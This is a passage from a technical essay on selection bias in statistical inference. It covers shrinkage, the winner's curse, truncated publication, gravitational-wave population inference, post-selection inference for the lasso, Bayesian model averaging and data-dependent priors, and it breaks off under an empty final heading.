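or as 0 if this is negative. If both standard errors are 1 and the estimates are 2.5 and 1.5, the variance is 0 and both versions get an estimate of 2.0. If the estimates are 4.5 and 1.5, the variance is 3.5 and the winner gets 4.17. When the true means differ by two standard errors, the method still treats the versions as identical about a third of the time. Even ten candidates provide little information about τ². If all ten treatments had the same effect, their estimates would vary as much as the laboratory's did about one time in seven.

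Berman and colleagues add that shrinkage can underestimate a winner that really is far better than the rest. It still performed well in a simulation based on tests from the Optimizely platform, with two to ten versions and a mixture of small and null effects. For that setting, they recommend shrinkage to minimize mean squared error and cross-fitting to minimize bias in the chosen version's estimate. The recommendations differ because mean squared error includes variability as well as bias, and shrinkage reduces variability but adds some bias. When all standard errors are equal, shrinkage does not reverse the order of the versions, so it cannot improve the choice between them.

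Standard errors often differ, and shrinkage can then change the order of the estimates. If μ = 0 and τ² = 1, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the usual version of Tweedie's formula assumes equal variances and cannot remove selection bias when they differ. Dividing each estimate by its standard error does not solve the problem, because it discards information about the sizes of the effects. When the variances are also estimated, selection can favour candidates whose variance looks small by chance. Banerjee and colleagues therefore shrink the means and variances together.

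Correlated errors also distort the estimate of τ². Suppose the laboratory tests its compounds on one plate, so that the errors, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5, and the true effects have a variance of 0.5. Half of the error variance is shared and moves all the estimates together, so only the other half spreads them out. The variance among the estimates is then about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and an analyst who subtracts 1 for measurement error will conclude that all the compounds are equally good. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, show that the winner's curse is also smaller when errors are positively correlated. If all the effects are equal, a correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so the estimate for the winner among ten worthless treatments is too high by 1.09 at ρ = 0.5, compared with 1.54 for independent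 errors.

Tan and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling the data many times. Each time, they compare the largest new estimate with the original estimate for the same candidate. They then subtract the average difference from the winner's original estimate. Their method extends one from *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013), which found empirical Bayes slightly better where it applies but noted that it is intractable in many situations.

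A more basic question is which candidates belong together, which Efron calls "relevance". The hierarchical model treats the candidates as *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests that one effect is larger than another. If the laboratory's winner is the only candidate from a drug class with a typical effect of 2, shrinking it towards 2 by the same fraction gives 2.17 instead of 1.03. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating the effects for all 120 combinations of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups as exchangeable. They recommend including known differences in the model, so that each estimate shrinks towards a prediction for its own type, but acknowledge that this can be difficult.

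Sometimes the useful information comes from outside the study. Gelman and colleagues discuss a finding that 52% of the children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 44% for other parents. They count about 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, but these all divide the same data in different ways, so they provide little information about how large such effects usually are. Earlier research shows that differences in sex ratios are typically below one percentage point. A Bayesian analysis with a fairly vague prior put the probability of a positive effect at only 58%.

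### When only the selected cases survive

So far, the analyst has had results for all the candidates. A reader of published studies often has only the selected ones, and fitting a normal distribution to them as if they were all the candidates can fail completely. Suppose true effects have mean 0 and variance 1, each estimate has a measurement variance of 1, and researchers publish only estimates above 1.96. The published estimates then have a mean of 2.61 and a variance of 0.32. Because this variance is less than the measurement variance, the simple method sets τ² to 0 and estimates every published effect as 2.61, when the true effects in those studies average 1.30.

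To correct the fit, let λ stand for the unknown features of the shared distribution, such as its mean and variance. Let m(y | λ) be the density of all estimates given λ, and s(λ) the chance that a randomly drawn candidate passes. A published estimate has density m(y | λ)p(y)/s(λ). Since p(y) does not involve λ, the likelihood from n published estimates is proportional to

m(y₁ | λ) × … × m(yₙ | λ) / s(λ)ⁿ.

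This is the mixed regime with many survivors. Dividing by s(λ)ⁿ accounts for the truncation. Without this correction, the analyst mistakes the effect of selection for a feature of the candidates.

Once the shared distribution is known, each survivor has the ordinary posterior, proportional to g(θ | λ)f(y; θ). It needs no selection term because the survivor's effect and estimate were drawn together, as in the random-parameter regime. Leaving out the term assumes that each candidate had only one chance to pass. In the example, an estimate of 2.5 gives a posterior estimate of 1.25.

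The published results may not reveal the shared distribution clearly. Each distribution in the table produces published estimates with an average of 2.61.

| Mean of true effects | Variance of true effects | Share published | Posterior mean when y = 2.5 | Posterior mean when y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 0 | 32% | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 8% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.7% | 1.13 | 2.25 |

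The variances of the published estimates are 0.27, 0.32 and 0.36, so a reader would need hundreds of studies to tell the distributions apart. The distributions differ greatly in the number of unpublished failures they imply, but much less in the estimate for a study that reported 2.5. This is because Tweedie's formula uses the slope of the log density at y, and removing the estimates below a sharp threshold rescales the density above it without changing that slope. The formula therefore needs no truncation term, provided there are enough published estimates near y to measure the slope.

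### Black holes and the detection limit

Astronomers face this problem with gravitational waves, the ripples in space from merging black holes and neutron stars. Detectors register only signals that are strong enough, so the observed mergers are not representative of all mergers. *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases* (Mandel, Farr and Gair, 2018) derives the same likelihood as above, with s(λ) as the fraction of mergers that the detectors would register.

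For lighter binaries, the volume of space in which we can detect a merger grows as the 5/2 power of the *chirp mass*, a combination of the two masses that determines the signal's strength, so doubling the chirp mass multiplies the volume by 5.7. If light binaries and binaries twice as heavy were equally common, 85% of the detected binaries would be heavy ones. An analyst who left out s(λ) would conclude that 85% of all binaries are heavy.

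Mandel and colleagues say that the most common mistake is to multiply each event's likelihood by its probability of detection as well. Suppose a detected signal fits a light and a heavy binary equally well, and the two types are equally common. Each type then has a probability of 50%. Multiplying by the detection probabilities would raise the heavy binary's probability to 85%. This is wrong because the analyst already has the data, and the detectors would have registered the same data from either source, so p(y) cancels again. The population model therefore enters the calculation twice, in each event's likelihood and in the detected fraction, as *Gravitational-wave hierarchical inference from population samples* (2026) describes. To estimate the detected fraction, astronomers add simulated signals to the search and count how many pass the same threshold, a method that *Sampling the full hierarchical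 population posterior distribution in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2025) sets out.

Mould, Tenorio and Gerosa (2026), in *Gravitational-wave astronomy requires population-informed parameter estimation*, apply both parts of the result by including a selection term when they fit the population but not in the posterior for each event given the population. Astronomers had singled out one event, GW231123, for its large masses and fast spins. The estimated spin of its faster-spinning black hole is 0.94 (the maximum is 1) when the event is analysed alone under a conventional prior, and 0.84 when the population is used as the prior.

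The estimated mass of its heavier black hole barely changes, from 129 to 127 times the mass of the Sun. The estimates for its rivals also fall, which raises the probability that it is the heaviest in the catalogue from 80% to at least 99%. Shrinkage can therefore strengthen a claim that the winner is the best, if the winner's measurement is precise enough.

Mould and colleagues also advise against adding "cherrypicked" events to a population fit. Astronomers announce some detections early because they look interesting, and the detected fraction does not account for that choice. Mould and colleagues instead use the existing catalogue to form a prior for such an event. For GW241011, this prior lowers the estimate of a combined measure of the two spins from 0.51 to 0.45.

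### Combining an estimated prior with guaranteed coverage

With an estimated prior, the intervals contain the true effect at the stated rate on average if the prior is accurate, but they do not guarantee selective coverage. Woody, Padilla and Scott (2018), in *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals*, give an example in which 90% of true effects are 0, the rest are normal with variance 3, and the analyst studies only estimates above 2 or below −2. The 90% credible intervals cover almost every zero effect but fewer than half of the very strong ones. Woody and colleagues therefore use the prior only to choose which of many valid confidence intervals to report.

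The analyst starts from the density of an estimate given that it passed the selection rule. For each possible parameter value θ₀, the analyst finds the estimates compatible with θ₀ by excluding tails with a total probability of 10%. The confidence set contains every θ₀ compatible with the observed estimate. Its selective coverage is 90% however the analyst divides the 10% between the upper and lower tails.

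With θ₀ = 0 and the same selection rule, a set that excludes 5% in each tail leaves out 0 when the estimate is above 2.84 or below −2.84. If the whole 10% is in the upper tail, the set leaves out 0 when the estimate is above 2.61, but never when the estimate is negative. The second choice is better if most real effects are positive. Woody and colleagues choose how to split the 10% between the tails separately at every θ₀, to minimise the average length of the intervals under the estimated prior.

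The prior must not depend on the estimate whose interval it will determine, because a prior concentrated on the observed value would destroy the coverage. Woody and colleagues therefore divide the candidates into groups and estimate each group's prior from the other groups, without assuming a particular shape for it. A bad prior then makes the intervals longer than necessary but does not reduce their coverage. In simulations where they deliberately assumed the wrong shape, coverage stayed between 89% and 91%, and the intervals were still about 10% shorter than the standard ones that condition on selection.

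The method shortened the intervals by 10% when the parameters and data were drawn together, and by 6% when the parameters were fixed. It works in both cases because the coverage holds for each fixed θ. But the analyst must know the selection rule, which an ordinary hierarchical analysis of all the candidates does not require. Woody and colleagues derived the guarantee for a threshold fixed in advance, but coverage was still about 90% in a simulation where the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set the threshold from the data.

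Another analysis measured how much more often two neurons fire together than they would by chance, using thousands of pairs. Among pairs with test statistics above 2 or below −2, the average interval was 3.38 wide, compared with 3.81 for the standard method. About 85% of the intervals were shorter than the standard ones. The rest were longer, including some for the largest test statistics, because the method shortens intervals close to the threshold, where selected estimates are most common.

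## Regression after the variables were selected

Selecting the variables in a regression can change what an estimate measures, because the meaning of each coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. Choosing which compound or gene to report does not have this effect.

A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, the *predictors*, and the weights are its *coefficients*. When there are many candidate predictors, analysts often let an algorithm choose among them. A popular choice is the *lasso*, which finds the coefficients b₁, b₂, … that minimise

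½ × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …).

The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly 0, and the analyst drops those predictors. If the predictors are uncorrelated and the squared values of each sum to 1, the lasso keeps exactly those whose ordinary least-squares coefficients lie beyond ±λ, like a threshold rule. Analysts often then refit the smaller model by ordinary regression, and the winner's curse affects the refitted coefficients.

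### What a coefficient means in a chosen model

Suppose an outcome equals x₁ + x₂ plus random error, where the two predictors have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. In a regression on both predictors, the coefficient of x₁ is 1. In a regression on x₁ alone, it is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because x₁ also predicts part of the omitted x₂.

If a selected model is interpreted as true, every predictor the lasso dropped has a coefficient of 0. An analyst who keeps only x₁ and reports 1.5 as its effect with x₂ held constant is then wrong. The coefficients can instead be interpreted as describing the best linear approximation to the outcome that the selected predictors can give. The value 1.5 is then correct, because it is the best weight for predicting the outcome from x₁ alone. Panigrahi, Taylor and Weinstein (2016), in *Pliable Methods for Post-Selection Inference Under Convex Constraints*,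 define their target in this second way, although they assume a true linear model for most of their calculations.

Bi and colleagues give the example of two analysts looking for mutations that affect HIV's resistance to the drug lamivudine. One screens the mutations one at a time, runs the lasso on those that pass and their interactions, and ends with 14 terms. The other starts by running the lasso on all 91 mutations and ends with 22. Both models include the mutation P184V. Its coefficient is a different quantity in each model if the models are treated as best approximations, though it would be the same number in each if both models were true. They conclude that both reports can be valid in large samples if each analyst accounts for their own selection, but they warn readers against interpreting the coefficients as if one of the models were correct.

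### The datasets that lead to the same choice

The selection-adjusted posterior divides by s(θ), where θ is now the list of coefficients in the selected model. Computing s(θ) requires knowing for which datasets the lasso would have selected the same model.

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 and squared values that each sum to 1, the lasso with λ = 2 keeps both with positive coefficients exactly when both least-squares coefficients exceed 1.33. It keeps both with opposite signs only when one least-squares coefficient exceeds 4 and the other is below −4. The datasets that lead to this pair therefore form four separate regions, one for each combination of signs. Panigrahi and colleagues condition on the signs as well as the list of predictors, which leaves a single region with flat sides. Intervals that are right 90% of the time given each combination of signs are also right 90%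 of the time given only the list.

The selection probability is then the chance that several correlated normal estimates all fall in this region. With 17 selected predictors, it is an integral over at least 17 dimensions, which usually has no formula. Panigrahi and Taylor (2017) explain in *Scalable methods for Bayesian selective inference* why this is a bigger problem for Bayesians than for frequentists. A frequentist can simulate selected datasets at one fixed θ without knowing s(θ), but a Bayesian has to compare different values of θ and so needs to know how s(θ) varies.

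### Why noise helps

Both papers add randomness to the selection step. Panigrahi and Taylor draw a normal variable for each predictor and add these draws to the lasso's objective. Panigrahi and colleagues run the lasso on only part of the data and then use all the data for inference, which is called *data carving*. The two approaches are nearly equivalent in large samples, just as holding back data was nearly equivalent to adding noise for a single mean.

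The benefit can be measured by the Fisher information that remains for inference. The table gives this as a percentage of the information in the full data, for an estimate with a standard error of 1 and a threshold of 1.96. The noise is a standard normal draw, which corresponds to selecting with half the data. The figures come from direct calculation.

| True effect | Selection without noise | Selection with noise, then all the data | Data splitting, half for each step |
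|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3% | 53% | 50% |
| 0 | 12% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% | 50% |

Without noise, the estimate has to pass the threshold by itself, so a selected estimate gives little information about a true effect far below the threshold. With noise, the noise draw can push the estimate past the threshold. Neufeld and colleagues explain carving's advantage over plain splitting by dividing the information in the selection half into two parts. One part is used to choose the model, and carving recovers the other, which splitting discards. When the choice is easy, the discarded part is large, as in the bottom row.

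Noise makes the selection less accurate. In this example, it lowers the chance of selecting an effect of 4 from 98% to 93% and more than triples the chance of selecting an effect of 0. The chosen model also depends on the random draw, which Bi and colleagues admit many statisticians will dislike. They reply that the data and the analyst's train of thought were already random.

Carving also requires a selection rule that the analyst can write down, and Neufeld and colleagues note that ready-made software is scarce. Splitting avoids both problems, but it gives no estimate for a rare predictor if none of the held-out cases have it. Panigrahi and colleagues analysed the same HIV data, which cover 633 cases and include mutations that occur as few as 11 times, and used 80% of the cases for selection. A mutation with 11 carriers has about an 8% chance of being absent from the remaining 20%. The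 lasso selected 17 mutations, and the carved intervals were shorter than those from the held-out cases alone.

### Replacing an integral with an optimisation

Panigrahi and colleagues approximate s(θ) using the fact that when a normal variable lands in a region far from its mean, it usually lands near the region's closest point to the mean. If that point is D standard errors away, the probability of landing in the region is roughly exp(−D²/2). Finding the closest point is an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly even with many predictors.

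This first approximation is too crude near the boundary because it gives every θ inside the region a selection probability of 1, including those that would often fail selection. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore add a *barrier*, a penalty of log(1 + 1/d) for a point at distance d inside the boundary, which moves the solution away from the edge.

For the earlier four-effect example, with an estimate of 2.5 and noise added before selection, the table compares the adjusted posterior from the exact s(θ) with those from the two approximations.

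| True effect | Exact | Closest point only | With the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 33.4% | 23.6% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 51.0% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The barrier works well here, but the proofs for regression cover only coefficients whose distance from 0, measured in standard errors, grows with the sample size. For coefficients that stay within a few standard errors of the threshold, where selection is uncertain, the evidence comes from simulations.

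Panigrahi and Taylor reduce the size of the optimisation, which makes problems with thousands of candidate predictors manageable. If the noise is independent for each predictor, the condition that the lasso drops a given predictor has a simple one-dimensional probability, so the optimisation does not have to search over the dropped predictors.

Both papers finish by drawing samples from the approximate posterior with a *Langevin sampler*, which repeatedly moves θ a small distance in the direction that increases the log posterior and then adds a random normal step. Each move requires solving the optimisation once. With a flat prior, the direction depends on the difference between the observed estimates and the estimates at the optimum, which are roughly those a selected dataset would give under the current θ. The samples give intervals for any function of the coefficients, such as a difference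 or ratio.

### How well the intervals perform

Panigrahi and colleagues simulated 50 datasets at each of three signal strengths, with 500 observations and 100 mildly correlated predictors. About 90% of the true coefficients came from a normal distribution with variance 0.1 and the rest from one with a larger variance. They ran the lasso on half the observations. They compared four methods, including the frequentist one from *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, which conditions on selection from all the data without added noise. The other three use flat priors and give nominal 90% intervals.

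| Signal and measure | Adjusted, all data | Unadjusted, all data | Held-out half only | Conditional, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: coverage | 88% | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| Strong: average width | 3.92 | 3.33 | 4.80 | 8.38 |
| Weak: coverage | 90% | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Weak: average width | 4.22 | 3.31 | 4.77 | 10.73 |

The adjusted intervals are 18% narrower than those from splitting when the signal is strong and 12% narrower when it is weak, with similar coverage. The adjusted posterior mean also predicts better, with a relative error of 0.21 compared with 0.25 for splitting when the signal is strong. The widths in the last column exclude infinite intervals, which made up 1.4% of intervals with the strong signal and 4.7% with the weak one.

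Panigrahi and Taylor ran harder tests, in which the number of candidates often exceeded the number of observations. These are some of their coverage results for nominal 90% intervals:

| True effects | Observations, predictors | Selection method | Adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 1,000 | Lasso | 86% | 23% |
| None | 1,000, 200 | Lasso | 90% | 51% |
| 20 large | 500, 3,000 | Lasso | 84% | 69% |
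| Many small, some larger | 200, 1,000 | Lasso | 91% | 34% |
| Many small, some larger | 200, 1,000 | Single best predictor | 72% | 51% |

The adjustment helps in every row, but coverage in the last row is still well below 90%. In that row, the true effects are spread over 1,000 predictors, while the fitted model includes only one and treats everything else as random error. Panigrahi and Taylor also tested two rounds of screening, as when one laboratory narrows the list and another screens what remains. With 200 observations, 1,000 predictors and no true effects, adjusting for both rounds raised coverage from 39% to 87%.

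None of these simulations tests Dawid's argument. The unadjusted analysis puts a flat prior on the selected coefficients and treats all the others as exactly 0, but in most of the simulations the true coefficients follow neither assumption. The results show that this common way of refitting a model after the lasso is unreliable, as Dawid would have expected from such a prior.

### Selecting whole groups: a brain-imaging study

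Predictors sometimes belong together, such as measurements from the same part of the brain. The *group lasso* keeps or drops a whole group by penalising the Euclidean length of its coefficient vector. For a group of two uncorrelated predictors, it keeps the group when the two estimates, plotted as a point, fall outside a circle of radius λ. This selection region has a curved boundary, so methods that rely on flat sides do not work.

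Panigrahi, MacDonald and Kessler (2020), in *Approximate Post-Selective Inference for Regression with the Group LASSO*, solve this by conditioning on the direction of the group's coefficients, which is the counterpart of sign for a group. Once the direction is fixed, the length γ only has to be positive. The change of coordinates adds a factor to the selection probability. For g uncorrelated predictors this factor is (γ + λ)^(g − 1), because the circumference of a circle or the surface area of a sphere grows with its radius. The method also holds fixed any remaining association between the outcome and the dropped predictors, so the formula for the posterior is the same whether the selected model is true or only an approximation.

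They applied the method to data from 785 people in the Human Connectome Project to predict accuracy on a memory task from activity at 236 brain locations. At each noise level they tried, the group lasso selected one brain system, involved in controlling tasks. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals for the locations in that system. For the adjusted posterior, the noise matches the stated share of the data.

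| Share of data used for selection | Adjusted posterior | Held-out data only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.72 | 5.10 |
| 67% | 5.99 | 6.17 |
| 90% | 10.03 | 11.77 |

The adjusted intervals are 3% to 15% narrower, a smaller gain than in the lasso simulations. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the widths in the last column imply that an unadjusted analysis of all the data would give intervals about 3.6 wide. Even in the top row, the adjusted intervals are about 30% wider than that. Part of the extra width probably comes from conditioning on the direction and the leftover associations, which contain more information about the data than the identity of the selected system does. The true coefficients are unknown, so the study cannot show which intervals contain them.

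### Can a prior come after selection?

An analyst cannot easily write down a prior for the coefficients before knowing which model the lasso will pick. In their group lasso paper, Panigrahi and colleagues let both the model and the prior depend on the data, but only through the selection event, which the analysis conditions on. The earlier paper, on the lasso, argues that anyone who accepts choosing a model after selection has no reason to object to choosing the prior then too. Bi and colleagues imagine an analyst who sees which mutations the algorithm chose and then consults the scientific literature to choose a prior.

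A distribution chosen after looking at the data can still be a prior, because a prior only has to precede the evidence that updates it. Someone who knows only that the lasso kept certain predictors has beliefs about those predictors' coefficients, and the adjusted likelihood then updates these beliefs with the additional information in the exact estimates.

For this to work, the beliefs have to include what the analyst learned from the selection. In the earlier example, where half of all treatments have an effect of 0 and half have an effect of 2, learning that a treatment passed the threshold raised the probability of a real effect from 50% to 95.4%. If the analyst uses 95.4% as the prior and applies the adjusted likelihood for an estimate of 2.5, the posterior probability of a real effect is 95.3%, the same as the unadjusted posterior with the original prior. If the analyst uses 50% as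 the prior after selection, the posterior probability is 49%, because the adjustment removes the evidence in the selection from the likelihood and the prior doesn't include it either.

A more serious practical difficulty is that few analysts know only the list of selected predictors when they choose a prior. They have usually seen plots and coefficients too, and a prior influenced by those uses the same data twice. Priors that an analyst sets separately for each possible model may also contradict one another. In the example with x₁ and x₂, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the coefficients in the model with both predictors. The coefficient of x₁ in the model without x₂ is θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, so beliefs about the larger model already determine the prior for the smaller one. An analyst who ignores this constraint loses the usual guarantee of coverage averaged over the prior.

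All three papers use flat or very wide priors in their experiments, so they do not show how informative priors chosen after selection would perform. Holding back data makes a flat prior less harmful, as Rasines and Young found for a single mean.

### Averaging over models

A Bayesian can avoid selecting a model by giving every possible model a prior probability. With m candidate predictors there are 2ᵐ models, one for each subset. Within each model, the included coefficients have their own prior and the others are 0. The posterior probability of a model is proportional to its prior probability times the average of its likelihood over its prior for the coefficients. In this method, called *Bayesian model averaging*, the posterior for a coefficient is the average of its posteriors under the models, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities. No selection takes place before the analysis.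 If the analyst later reports only the predictors that the lasso would have kept, Dawid's argument applies, provided that the prior is right.

Averaging over models does not automatically account for the number of candidate predictors. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, distinguish a penalty for the number of coefficients in a model from a penalty for the number of candidates. The first comes from the average likelihood, because a large model spreads its prior over many values that fit badly. It does not depend on how many other predictors the analyst considered. The second has to come from the prior probabilities of the models.

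A common prior includes each predictor independently with probability ½, which makes all models equally probable. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and the data are 20 times as probable if predictor 1 has an effect as if it has none (a *Bayes factor* of 20). The probability that predictor 1 belongs in the model is then 20/21, or 95%, whether there is one candidate or a hundred. With a hundred candidates, this prior implies that about 50 have real effects.

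Scott and Berger instead treat the inclusion probability w as unknown. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a particular model with k of the m predictors has prior probability

1/[(m + 1) × C(m, k)],

where C(m, k) is the number of models of that size. Each size is equally probable, and the models of that size share its probability equally. The model with no predictors is therefore m times as probable in advance as the model with predictor 1 alone. The table shows what this does when every other candidate has a Bayes factor of 0.3, which is mild evidence against an effect.

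| Number of candidates | Probability that predictor 1 belongs, w = ½ | Probability that predictor 1 belongs, w unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 95% | 22% |

Because so many candidates failed, w is probably low, and predictor 1 needs stronger evidence. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this penalty depends on the other candidates' results. If all ten candidates had a Bayes factor of 20, w would probably be high, and the probability for predictor 1 would rise to 99.5%.

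Averaging over w is safer than replacing it with a single estimate, as empirical Bayes does. If every candidate has a Bayes factor below 1, the value of w that best fits the data is 0. Plugging in that value makes the analyst certain that no predictor has an effect, even if the evidence against each one is weak. Scott and Berger warn about this problem, which can also happen at w = 1.

### Reporting only the top model

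An analyst who computes all these probabilities and then reports only the most probable model discards the uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose two predictors are strongly correlated and the posterior looks like this:

| Predictors in the model | Posterior probability | Coefficient of x₁ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 45% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| x₂ only | 35% | 0 | – |
| Both | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

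In the top model, the coefficient of x₁ is 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. Averaged over the models, the coefficient has a mean of 0.86, a standard deviation of 0.70, and a 35% probability of being exactly 0. The top model's interval is correct only if that model is true, which has a probability of less than half in this analysis. The prior on w changes the models' probabilities but does not remove the uncertainty about which model is true.

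Reading the top model as a best linear approximation avoids claiming that x₂ has no effect, but it changes the quantity being estimated. Model averaging can estimate this new quantity too. The coefficient of x₁ in the approximation that uses only x₁ is a fixed combination of the full model's coefficients, such as θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, so the analyst can calculate it for each draw from the averaged posterior. If the prior for the full model is accurate, the analyst does not need to divide by s(θ), even if the lasso chose x₁.

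Model averaging is therefore the better choice when the analyst can list the candidate models in advance and defend a prior for them. Without a credible prior, carving with a written selection rule better protects the reported coefficients. Averaging can also require heavy computation. The 91 HIV mutations alone allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ models, and in practice a sampler visits only a small fraction of them. Averaging also covers only the models on the list, so if a plot suggests an interaction that nobody had considered, adding it afterwards is further selection using the data.

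## When the selection rule is unknown or informal

An analyst who adds an interaction after noticing it in a plot has used the data to choose a model, but usually could not write down the rule they followed. Dividing by s(θ) requires p(y) for every dataset that might have occurred, so the analyst would have to know what they would have done after seeing a plot of each one. They know p(y) only for the dataset they have, and that value cancels from the posterior because it does not depend on θ.

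### Why the published results cannot reveal the rule

García Rasines and Young limit their methods to selection functions that the analyst knows very precisely. They call inference with a fully unknown function "ill-posed", because different combinations of rule and effect predict the same data. Suppose the published estimates of one effect, each with a standard error of 1, follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Both lines of this table fit them:

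| True effect | Chance that someone publishes an estimate of y |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 for every y |
| 1 | e^(y − 5) for y up to 5, and 1 above that |

In the second line, an estimate one unit higher is 2.7 times as likely to be published, which moves the whole bell curve up by one unit. The two lines differ only for estimates above 5, which make up about 0.1% of the published results in either case. Even several thousand published estimates would hardly show whether the effect is 1 or 2. A Bayesian can give each line a prior probability, but the posterior probabilities will be almost the same as the prior ones.

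Outside information can help. Under the second line, researchers publish only about 3% of their studies, so a reader who learns from a trial registry that most studies were published can reject that line.

### Giving the rule a prior

Bayarri and DeGroot (1987), in *Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models*, studied unknown selection functions in a setting where, according to García Rasines and Young, selection acts on each observation separately, as in the albinism study. If w(y) is the chance that an observation with value y is recorded, and s(θ) is now the overall chance of recording a single observation, selection multiplies the ordinary likelihood by w(y₁) × … × w(yₙ) and divides it by s(θ)ⁿ. A Bayesian can describe w with a few unknown quantities, such as a cutoff, and give them a prior along with θ.

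This restriction suits a journal that accepts or rejects many studies, because each published study provides some information about w. It does not suit an analyst who picks one question after looking at a whole dataset, because that single decision reveals almost nothing about what they would have done with other data.

The assumed form of w also matters. *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (2011) notes that little empirical evidence exists to guide the choice, and that such models have to substitute assumptions for the missing data. A more recent approach, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, averages over several models of publication bias. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the prior for the effect size and the weight on the model with no effect can both pull this method's estimates towards zero.

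### Bounding the posterior over a class of rules

In *Robust Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models*, Bayarri and Berger (1998) have the analyst specify only two extreme selection rules, then find the largest and smallest values that a posterior quantity can take under any rule between them. In one example, a journal publishes every study significant at the 5% level (one-sided), and those significant only at the 10% level if the editors consider them important. The chance of publication is then 0 for a test statistic below 1.282, 1 above 1.645, and unknown in between.

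They work out a second example with exponential data, such as waiting times with an unknown mean θ. Someone records a time only if it is long enough, with a cutoff somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The recorded times average 2, and the prior is proportional to 1/θ. If the cutoff is c, the chance of recording a time is s(θ) = exp(−c/θ), so the posterior is proportional to

θ^(−n − 1) × exp(−n(2 − c)/θ),

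and its mean is n(2 − c)/(n − 1). Bayarri and Berger prove that sharp cutoffs at 0.8 and 1.2 give the extreme answers even if the chance of recording rises gradually between those values. The first and last columns of estimates below come from direct calculation. The last one gives every cutoff in the range equal prior weight and assumes that all the recorded times exceed 1.2.

| Recorded times | Posterior mean, ignoring selection | Range over the rules | Posterior mean, prior on the cutoff |
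|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 to 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.89 to 1.33 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 2.04 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.83 |

More data narrow the range, but its width never falls below 0.4, the difference between the two cutoffs. A simpler bounding method that Bayarri and Berger tried first was too crude to be useful. Its range widened as the sample grew, from 0.86–1.68 with ten times in the sample to 0.58–1.98 with fifty.

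The last column keeps improving because a reader can infer the cutoff from the individual times. If the cutoff were 0.8, some of the fifty times should lie between 0.8 and 1.2, but none do. The data therefore favour a cutoff of 1.2 over one of 0.8 by more than 600 million to 1. For a reader who knows only the average time and the sample size, the odds are 1.5 to 1 however large the sample is.

An analyst with the individual times can also avoid the uncertain part of the rule by discarding any times below 1.2 and treating 1.2 as a known cutoff, since every time above it gets recorded. Similarly, a reader of the journal could use only the studies with test statistics above 1.645. This requires knowing some level above which nothing goes missing, and an analyst who explored a single dataset informally has no such level.

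### Choosing the model, prior or outcome after looking

As Mandel and Rinott warned, Dawid's argument assumes that the analyst chose the model, the prior and the loss function in advance. It compares values of θ under one prior and one likelihood, so it does not cover an analyst who changes either because of the data.

Suppose the laboratory's winning estimate is 2.5 with a standard error of 1, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior has mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.71. If the analyst uses this posterior as a new prior and adds the same estimate again, the mean becomes 1.67 and the standard deviation 0.58. Repeating this often enough would make the analyst nearly certain that the effect is 2.5. Correct updating uses the estimate only once, because someone who already knows it learns nothing from hearing it again. *On econometric inference and multiple use of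 the same data* (2015) concludes that Bayesian theory cannot justify using data more than once. It quotes James Berger conceding that, in strict logic, the criticism of data-dependent priors "cannot be refuted".

Moving a prior towards a surprising result has a similar effect to counting the same estimate twice, which few analysts would do on purpose. Changing a prior is legitimate if the analyst had overlooked something already known, but a reader cannot tell whether the analyst would also have remembered it after a disappointing result.

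Now suppose the analyst changes the model by dropping an outlying patient. The estimated treatment effect is 1.0 (standard error 0.6) with the patient included and 2.0 (standard error 0.5) without. An analyst who reports 2.0 ± 0.5 is treating the outlier as certain to be a recording error. If the probability of an error is really 60%, averaging over both possibilities gives an estimate of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.73, using flat priors for the effect.

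Changing the loss function does not change the posterior, but it can reverse the decision. If a product has a 40% chance of being an improvement, a company that considers launching a poor product as bad as missing a good one will not launch it. If the company decides after seeing the result that missing a good product is twice as bad, it will launch the product.

Some reuse of the data is hard to avoid in practice. *Error and Inference* (2011) says that a Bayesian should in principle use the data only once, to find the posterior for everything unknown, but that analysts often rely on a series of posteriors, each based on earlier decisions. Even when a program searches a fixed list of models, the ones it has already rejected determine which it tries next.

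### When the analyst runs only one analysis

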